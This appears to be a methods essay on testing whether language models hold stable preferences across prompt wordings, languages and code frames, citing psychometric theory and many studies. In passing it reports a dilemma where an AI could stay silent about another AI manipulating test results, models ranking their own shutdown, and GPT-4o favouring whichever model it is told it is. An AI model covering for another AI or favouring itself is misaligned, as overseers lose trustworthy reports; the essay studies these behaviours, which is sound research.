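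If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can detect changes even when the answer stays the same. The index in *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the log-probability of each prompt's response changes under each equivalent prompt, divided by the response's length in tokens. If "sea" has probability 0.99 under one wording and 0.66 under another, a model at temperature 0 answers "sea" both times, but the index is ln(0.99/0.66), or about 0.41. On multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt template had a much larger effect than paraphrasing. For Llama 3 8B, the index was 1.11 for templates and 0.11 for paraphrases.

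The index does not work directly across languages. "Mer" is an unlikely reply to an English question whatever the model prefers, so comparing the strict and French frames this way would show a huge difference. The evaluator should compare the probability of choosing the sea, whichever word each frame uses for it.

### Splitting the variance

Pairwise measures show that frames disagree, but not how much of the variation between answers comes from the items, the frames or chance. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, separates these sources. Let X_if be the log-odds that the model picks option A on item i in frame f. Then

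X_if = μ + I_i + F_f + (IF)_if + E_if.

Here μ is the overall average, and I_i is the effect of the item, which is the same in every frame. F_f is the shift that a frame applies to all items, such as a general lean towards "yes" in code. The interaction (IF)_if is the additional effect of a frame on a particular item, and E_if is sampling noise. Separating the interaction from the noise requires repeated answers to the same item in the same frame.

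If the evaluator wants to rank the items by how strongly the model favours A, the reliability of an average over k frames with n answers each is

σ²_I/(σ²_I + σ²_IF/k + σ²_E/(kn)).

The shift F_f drops out because it doesn't change the order of the items. Suppose the item variance is 1.5, the item-by-frame variance is 1.0 and there are enough answers to make the noise negligible. One frame then has a reliability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.60, and the mean of five frames has a reliability of 1.5/1.7 = 0.88.

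A reliability of 0.88 means that another five frames of the same general kind would produce a similar average. Individual frames can still disagree often, because the correlation between any two of them is only 0.60. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution centred on zero, two frames with that correlation have the same majority answer on only about 70% of items. Using 20 frames would raise the reliability of the mean to 0.97 without making any two frames agree more often.

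The formula also treats the frames as random draws from a larger set, but evaluators choose them deliberately. A test with four conversational frames and one code frame could have a reliable mean even if the code frame reversed most of the answers. Treating the five frames as the only ones of interest doesn't help, because the interaction then counts as signal and the reliability is 1.0 when noise is negligible, however much the answers differ between frames.

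Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses a simulation to show that agreement between repeat runs can overstate reliability. Three simulated models rate 120 pieces of writing using four wordings of the same instructions. Repeat runs of a single model and wording have an alpha between 0.91 and 0.94, but the reliability of one rating is only 0.74 when differences between models and wordings also count as error. Averaging five repeat runs raises it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two models and two wordings raises it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for real models.

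Average scores can understate how much wording changes a model's individual choices, because opposite changes largely cancel out over many items. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in an average safety score. On a test of general knowledge, four wordings produced average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%.

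Messing's wordings also had to keep the answer format and reasoning level fixed. Changes to either may alter what the test measures, so Messing recommends making them separate factors in the design. For the holiday question, that means treating paraphrases as random draws within each frame and reporting the strict, casual, French, Chinese and code results separately. Five frames are also too few to estimate precisely how much frames vary. Kishore's 95% interval for the variance between four wordings, for example, runs from 0.016 to 0.996.

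### Frames as methods of measurement

These comparisons follow the reasoning of Campbell and Fiske (1959), who argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every psychological test combines a trait with a method, and that scores reflect both. They placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. A repeat run of the strict frame is therefore at the reliability end, and a comparison between the strict and code frames is much closer to the validity end.

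To separate trait from method, researchers need at least two of each. Suppose an evaluator tests 30 models on two choices, the sea over the mountains and coffee over tea, in the strict and code frames. Each cell of this invented matrix shows how strongly two sets of scores correlate across the models, with repeat runs in brackets:

| | Sea, strict | Coffee, strict | Sea, code | Coffee, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
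| Sea, strict | (0.90) | | | |
| Coffee, strict | 0.50 | (0.90) | | |
| Sea, code | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Coffee, code | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

- Scores for the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. The relevant values are 0.30 and 0.35. With 30 models, 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.17, so it fails.
- Those values should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are both 0.10 here. They do.
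- They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, 0.50 and 0.65. They don't.
- The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are involved. Two traits have only one relationship, so checking this takes at least three.

The third failure is the most informative. A model's choice of the sea in code predicts its choice of coffee in code better than it predicts its choice of the sea in the strict frame. Perhaps some models pick the more conventional option whenever they write code. An evaluator who looked only at the repeat runs would see correlations of 0.90 and conclude that the test works well.

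Campbell and Fiske found this pattern throughout the psychology of their day. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Blumer and colleagues found a milder version in language models. A wording that favoured the first-listed option for names tended to do the same for cities, so part of its effect did not depend on the content.

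Researchers have started to apply the matrix to language models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using direct, paraphrased and translated questions as the matrix's methods. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates a new personality questionnaire with an established one across 25 models, although two questionnaires are fairly similar methods by Campbell and Fiske's standard. An evaluator with only one model can correlate across options instead, such as by scoring 50 companies for trust and for influence in each frame.

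### Disagreement in practice

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often five prompt templates lead to different answers. The items are American survey questions with two to five options, and groups such as Democrats and Republicans have different majority answers to them. The reference template asks for the number of an option. The other four ask which statement is closer to the model's "own view", replace the numbers with letters, add that there is no right answer, or list the options in reverse.

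For each template, the study reports the percentage of questions on which a model's choice differs from its choice under another template, averaged over the other four templates. Across three instruction-tuned models, these rates range from 28.0% to 51.0%. Reversing the options produces the highest rate in every model, between 47.2% and 51.0%.

The comparison with the reversed template raises the average disagreement rates of the other four templates. When its contribution is removed algebraically, those four disagree with one another on an average of 26%, 33% and 35% of questions in the three models. Option order is therefore the largest single source of disagreement, but much disagreement remains without it.

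The comparison doesn't include a repeat run of the same template, which would make these rates easier to interpret. In the main experiments, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability. If the template comparison used the same rule, random sampling can't explain much of the disagreement, but a tiny change in probability can still flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. The models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose divisive questions. Answers may well be steadier with larger models and less divisive questions.

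No published study appears to test strict, casual, translated and code frames on the same preference items. The closest studies each vary part of this set. Won and colleagues translated their 18 dilemmas but kept the single-letter answer, and Parikh changed the reply format in English only. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) presents a choice between two programming solutions as either descriptions or code, but it keeps the question in plain English, so only the presentation of the options changes, not the frame. These studies used different models and items, so their results can't be combined to show whether register, language or code changes a model's choices most.

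## Deciding whether an agreed answer is a preference

A model with a high agreement score gives the same answer in different frames, but not necessarily because it has a preference. It may prefer the sea, or "sea" may be its default word in every frame. Low agreement is just as ambiguous. The model may have no preference between the two holidays, or it may have a stable answer within each frame that changes from one frame to another.

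Two changes to the item help distinguish these explanations. The first describes the same holidays in different words, such as "the coast" for "the sea". The second keeps the word but makes the holiday worse, as in "a holiday by the sea in a week of constant rain".

| Explanation | Repeats and paraphrases of one frame | Different frames | New words, same holidays | Same word, worse holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
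| Preference | Agree | Agree | Choice stays | Choice shifts away |
| Shared artefact | Agree | Agree | Choice may change | Choice may stay |
| No preference | Often disagree | Often disagree | Choice may change | Choice shifts away, even for a small drawback |
| Separate answer in each frame | Agree | Disagree | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause |

A model may answer consistently within each frame but differently across frames. The frame may give the model information, as when a question in Chinese suggests that the user lives in China. The model may also have a habit tied to the form, such as naming a different default fruit when it answers in JSON. Stating the same information in every frame, such as the user's location, should remove a difference caused by information but not one caused by habit.

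A model that picks the same letter in both orders may have no preference between the options. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between a car and $3,000, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that models have learned to express indifference by repeating a letter. A position bias that matters only when the options are close would produce the same answers. Under either explanation, the model's choices put the value of the car between $1,000 and $10,000, which an evaluator could not have learned by testing only $3,000.

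### Stable rankings and shifting contexts

Mazeika and colleagues also provide the best-known evidence of agreement across frames. They found strong correlations between versions of their questions in seven languages, and between versions with altered spelling, wording or option labels. The rewordings were mild, such as "Which of these choices would you select?" for "Which option do you prefer?" For each version, they fitted a utility to every outcome, which is a number that is higher the more strongly the model's choices favour that outcome. They used random rankings as a baseline.

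Random rankings are an easy baseline to beat, since a shared dislike of disasters such as asteroid strikes is enough. It is more reassuring that the correlations can fall when something important changes. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13.

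Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) object in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that these checks change the surface of the question but not the task the model is doing when it chooses. They made the choice part of a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A line above the options set the task, and a line below them told the model to reason within it before answering. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. Five models compared 50 outcomes based on Mazeika and colleagues' list, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money, animals saved and the model's own shutdown. In each version, each model saw every pair ten times in each order.

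Rankings from different contexts were broadly similar, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. For each of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings showed whether it placed preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for six regions when writing a school essay, for two when scripting a video blog, and for none in the other contexts.

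Exchange rates, which are ratios of two utilities, changed more. Mazeika and colleagues had used them to estimate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that difference is noise, because the highest of five uncertain estimates will exceed the lowest even if nothing has changed, and an exchange rate becomes unstable when a utility is close to zero. Between two contexts, the rate typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

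To compare the effects of context and wording, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rank 15 countries on traits from "better vibes" to life expectancy. The rankings differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts (37%), 3 of 30 tests of paraphrases (10%) and 8 of 150 tests of temperature (5%, about what chance would produce). The paraphrase figure comes from few tests, but it is far below the figure for contexts.

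Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose that differences between categories, such as between a human death and a gift of $100, account for 96% of the variance in utilities. If those differences were the same in two contexts, the utilities could correlate at 0.96 even if the rankings within each category were unrelated. The actual disagreement was milder, with average correlations within a category ranging from 0.88 for human lives to 0.96 for world events, although Qwen's rankings of human lives correlated at only 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most.

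The order can also stay the same while the exchange rates between outcomes change greatly. If two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 2 in one context and 1 and 5 in another, the second still ranks higher, but the exchange rate rises from 2 to 5.

The two studies also varied different things. Mazeika and colleagues put software logs that were irrelevant to the choice before a question. In Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks, the choice helps determine what goes into an article or a script, and the video blog also makes the model speak as the user. The video-blog question changes who is choosing and what follows from the choice, so under the conditions for matching frames it is a different item from the neutral question. The answers to the two can therefore differ without contradicting each other. The differences still matter to anyone who plans to use a ranking from neutral questions to predict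 what a model will write in a news article. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a changed preference from a changed guess about what the user expects.

### Changing the content

If a model picks an option because of what the option is, changing the option should change the answer. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested this for models' apparent preference for themselves. They gave GPT-4o a list of positive words (such as "love") and negative words (such as "war") and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. The score is the share of words placed in GPT's favour, so 0.5 means the model favoured neither.

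On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 0.984. Through the API, which gives the model no information about its identity, the leaning disappeared. Lehr and colleagues then added one line about identity to the system prompt:

| Identity in the system prompt | Share in GPT's favour |
|---|---|
| None | 0.527 |
| ChatGPT | 0.943 |
| Gemini | 0.002 |

The model's choice between GPT and Gemini depended on which name it had been given as its own. GPT-4o even assigned the positive words to Kingo, an invented model it could have learned nothing about in training, once the system prompt gave it that name. These results fit a preference for "whichever model I am" rather than a preference for GPT. An evaluator who tested only the website could have asked in seven languages, found excellent agreement, and wrongly reported that the model prefers GPT to Gemini.

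The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", so the name alone does not produce the effect. Lehr and colleagues also argue that role-play does not explain it, because instructing the models to be neutral barely reduced the effect. This evidence is weaker, since a model playing ChatGPT could play a ChatGPT that considers itself fair. The preference also did not reverse in every case. When the prompt told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was ChatGPT, its preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 0.989 to 0.556, which is close to no preference.

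Word association might have little to do with decisions, so Lehr and colleagues also had the two models rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. Each option was linked to one model or another, for example because a candidate had praised it. The models gave higher ratings to the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests, although often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

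The same approach works for the holiday item. The evaluator invents two villages, Arlen with a beach and Torve with mountain trails, and then swaps the descriptions. A model that prefers the sea will choose Arlen before the swap and Torve after it, while one that favours the name Arlen will choose Arlen both times.

### Varying the amount

A preference should also respond sensibly to degree. If a model would rather have a week by the sea than a concert ticket, a better weather forecast for the coast should not change its mind. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into "ladders". Each ladder has seven statements that differ in one valued property, ordered from least to most attractive. They compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, and recorded the share p of answers that chose the ladder's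 statement. A ladder passes against a given statement if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇,

so that improving the option never makes the model less likely to choose it.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these comparisons passed, ranging from 10.1% for a model with no post-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Unclear ladders can't explain the failures, because when models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Random sampling also explains little of the failure rate, because the temperature was 0.

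Some of these failures are preference cycles. For example, a model may prefer the better step to the worse one, the worse one to a concert ticket, and the concert ticket to the better step. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in under 1% of cases for the largest models, but they drew outcomes at random from a list where most are far apart in value. The ladders compare outcomes that are close in value, where contradictions are more likely.

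A single small dip makes a whole ladder fail the test, even though the shares mostly rose. On average, the closest curve that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation. A completely flat curve, though, passes. With reasoning, only 58% of Opus 4.6's curves rose significantly, the lowest figure in the study, so at least 22% passed without a significant rise. A flat curve can be reasonable when the other statement is trivial or terrible, but it is not evidence that the model detected the improvement.

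Reasoning raised the pass rate of GPT-5.4 from 41.3% to 58.6% and that of the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano from 25.3% to 58.2%. But GLM-4.5's rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues also found the most failures on religion and personal freedom and the fewest on life and species, so a model that passes on one subject may fail on another.

### Predicting what a model does unprompted

Forced choices would be more informative if they predicted what a model does when nobody asks for its preference. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of ranking 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness. For the stated ranking, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were asked directly which of two values matters more, in five wordings. For what the paper calls the revealed ranking, the models chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI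 system can report that another AI has manipulated its test results, or stay silent to protect medical research that might save lives.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated and revealed rankings | −0.115 | −0.318 |
| Alpha of stated rankings across five wordings | 0.629 | 0.550 |
| Alpha of revealed rankings across five settings | 0.692 | 0.762 |

Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. Neither negative correlation differs reliably from zero, because with 16 values the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.26. The correlations therefore don't show that the models choose the opposite of their stated answers. The stated answers agreed moderately well with each other but were almost useless for predicting choices in the dilemmas.

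Chiu and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences are more consistent than stated ones. But the gap is small for GPT-4o, and changing a question's wording is not comparable to changing a dilemma's setting. The dilemmas are also forced choices about imaginary situations. The study therefore shows that two kinds of forced choice give different results, which is a problem for anyone who relies on either, but not which one matches behaviour.

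In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise calling hypothetical choices "revealed". In their study, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, naming their choice on the first line before starting work. Models choosing between a shorter and a longer version of the same task were more likely to choose the shorter one when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models.

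Wang and colleagues also compared forced choices with free behaviour. Each model wrote 20 essays on anything it liked, and 84% of the essays were contemplative, often about memory, attention or silence. The researchers then created questions that called for this kind of writing and offered them alongside real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the invented questions to every category of real ones, so the forced choices here matched what the models wrote freely. The match may be partly due to style, because a language model produced the invented questions and the 20 models also tended to prefer well-written questions.

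Doing the task gives the choice a consequence, but it is unclear whether the consequence matters to the model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, but according to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use the models' preferences to motivate better work. The models may already have been doing their best, or may have treated the promised outcomes as fiction.

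In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) checked whether models' forced answers also appear in ordinary advice. They made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions, from student debt to the choice between two programming interfaces. They then asked each model, in fresh conversations, to argue for a given side, to help someone think through a hypothetical case, or to advise a user who was facing the decision and leaned one way.

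Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for the side the model had picked when forced to choose. Suppose the reply scores 3 when the user leans towards that side and −1 when the user leans against it. The average, 1, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, 2, measures the influence of the user's position. These measures closely resemble the content and position scores for option order.

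When asked to argue a side, all six models did so almost perfectly, and their own positions had no measurable influence. In the hypothetical cases, models one-sidedly criticised the user's view in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their forced answer, and in 16% when it matched. The forced choice therefore helped predict their free-text replies, but only in some kinds of conversation.

Replies that give no verdict are also ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both gave no verdict in about 88% of their advice on public policy. When forced to choose on the same questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% and Sonnet on 4%. An evaluator who read only the advice would consider the two models equally neutral.

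Pradhan and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on three open models. Ministral 14B followed the user's lean on policy almost completely, yet a probe could identify its forced choice with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. Probes trained on one type of conversation worked on the others, and pushing the internal activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three models. The probes may partly detect which side is more conventional, but the reversals are evidence that the signal affects what the model writes.

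### The case for reading agreement as preference

A strict English instruction, a Chinese question and a blank in a function have few surface features in common. There is no particular reason for their artefacts to push a model towards the same holiday, so if it chooses the sea in every frame, the simplest explanation is that it is responding to the sea itself. Campbell and Fiske make this argument for comparing methods that differ as much as possible.

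A rough calculation shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose that, before the test, a model is as likely as not to have a preference, and that a model with one gives the same majority answer in all five frames 90% of the time. A model without one, whose habits in each frame are unrelated, does so 1 time in 16, or about 6%. After seeing full agreement, the probability of a preference is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.0625) = 0.94.

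Pradhan and colleagues' probes strengthen this case, because they detected the same position inside the model even when its replies looked entirely different. If a single internal signal underlies several kinds of conversation, it makes sense to look for a preference that some frames express better than others. A differing answer in one frame would then be weaker evidence against that preference, just as a lawyer's speech for a client is poor evidence of the lawyer's own opinion.

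### The case against

The calculation assumes that the habits are unrelated, but the same training affects a model's answers in every frame. If a model without a preference would agree across all five frames 60% of the time, because "sea" is the typical holiday in most of its training text, the probability of a preference after full agreement is only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.60. Defaults such as oak, which models gave with and without a one-word instruction, suggest that shared habits are common. Adding more frames doesn't help if the same habit affects all of them.

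Training can also produce agreement directly. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a small model, Gemma 4 4B, for writing good arguments about moral dilemmas. Afterwards, reversing the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, from 45.3%). It also accepted a user's description of a situation more often (7.5%, from 5.2%) and matched slightly fewer fables with their morals (53.4%, from 56.5%). Adding four selected examples to the original model's prompt cut the verdict changes to 2.1% but raised its acceptance of users' descriptions to 29.0%.

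De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured the quality of moral judgement, so their results don't rule out that the trained model acquired firmer preferences. The results do show that stability under one change, such as option order, doesn't guarantee stability under another. The experiment used one small model and ran each training method once.

The most far-reaching objection is that preferences belong to contexts rather than to models. On this view, a neutral test question is just one more context. Trhlik and colleagues found that, relative to their own averages, all five models leaned towards richer countries under the neutral question and towards poorer ones in the video blog. Of the five contexts, the neutral one produced the second most unusual ranking of outcomes, after Reddit. Strict, French and Chinese versions of a neutral question might then agree because all three share the context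 of a test.

The objection is right about how far a result extends, but it doesn't rule out preferences. Someone who drinks coffee at breakfast and wine at dinner has consistent tastes, because the occasion changes what the drink is for. Kimi's switch from recommending Claude in English to DeepSeek in Chinese can be consistent in the same way. A general preference is in doubt only when the answer changes but nothing relevant to the choice does. If a model names mango in chat and apple in JSON, the evaluator can report two stable habits but can't say which fruit the model prefers overall.

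The holiday test falls between these cases. Agreement across its five frames would support a claim about direct questions and short code completions. The evaluator would have to test travel articles or a booking agent before extending the claim to them.

### How consistent people are

These standards would also disqualify many human answers. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections of human ratings of the kind developers use in post-training. They paired similar prompts rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Across all pairs, 19.9% were inconsistent in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. The large gap in PRISM suggests that the median overstates how often its ratings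 conflict, because annotators with very few pairs count as much as everyone else.

In one extreme conflict, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. On pairs of PluriHarms prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Their equivalence judgements are open to dispute. One pair contained two dangerous but slightly different requests: steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, which one annotator rated 100, and a plan to raise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown, which the same annotator rated 0.

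The analysis shows that some inconsistency is normal even when we would still say people have views. But its percentages can't serve as a human benchmark for forced choices. A rating can move from 60 to 80 without changing which of two options a person would pick, so two-option answers should conflict less often than ratings do.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types that largely match the explanations for agreement and disagreement between frames. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A person assembles a constructed preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it carries some information but can change with the wording. A measurement artefact comes from a faulty question or a careless reading. A genuine preference tends to be stable over time and across wordings, to predict behaviour and to fit with related attitudes. Of 44 conflicts over identical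 material in PRISM, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and only one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

Constructed preferences are a useful category for language models too. A model that picks the sea 65% of the time, and more often when the prompt mentions summer, may be weighing real features of the holidays differently each time. If so, its answers carry information about how it weighs those features, even though they don't show a firm preference.

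They also describe an error that no consistency check can find. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give stable ratings of the wrong quality. Likewise, a model that interprets "Which do you prefer?" as "Which should the user take?" in all five frames will give perfectly consistent answers. To detect this, the evaluator can change the user's circumstances, for example by adding that the user can't swim. If the model is choosing for itself, its answer should stay the same.

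### A decision procedure for the holiday question

In the invented results, the model picked the sea in 85% of strict answers, 80% of casual ones, 75% of French ones, 40% of Chinese ones and 15% of code completions. An evaluator can work through them in this order:

1. Rule out faults in the test. Both option orders had equal numbers of answers and every reply made a choice, but the function `preferred_holiday()` doesn't specify whose preference it returns.
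2. Group the frames by gaps that exceed the variation between repeats and paraphrases. The strict, casual and French frames belong together, and the code frame is clearly separate. The Chinese share has a 95% interval of about 25% to 55%, so even its majority is uncertain and it needs more answers.
3. Look for a reason behind each disagreement. State the same user location in every frame, and run a second function whose comment asks for the model's own preference.
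4. Challenge the agreement. Replace "sea" with "coast", swap the descriptions of Arlen and Torve, and make the seaside holiday worse.
5. Vary the amount. Add $20, $100 and $500 to the mountain holiday and find where the choice switches in each frame.
6. Compare the answer with a choice that the model carries out, such as writing a page about a day by the sea or a day in the mountains.
7. Limit the conclusion to the frames and tasks that support it.

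The evaluator should choose these follow-up tests before seeing the first results, as with the frames, and should report the original code frame alongside any replacement.

Before the follow-up tests, the results show only that the model usually picks the sea when asked directly in English or French, and the mountains when completing this function. They don't establish a preference for the sea in the sense used here, because the choice changes when the question is put as code.

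Suppose the second function then returns "sea" 78% of the time, and a larger Chinese sample with a stated location gives 72%. Suppose also that the model still chooses the village with the beach when the villages swap descriptions, and that it switches to the mountains at around $100 in every frame. The evaluator can reasonably report a moderate preference for the sea, and explain that the original function probably measured what the model chooses by default for other people.

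If the second function still returns "mountains" 85% of the time, the model has one stable answer in conversation and another in code, and the report should give both. If the preference disappears when "coast" replaces "sea", the agreement probably depended on the word "sea". If a $20 price difference changes the answer in every frame, the model is close to indifferent, however often it picked the sea when the two holidays cost the same.
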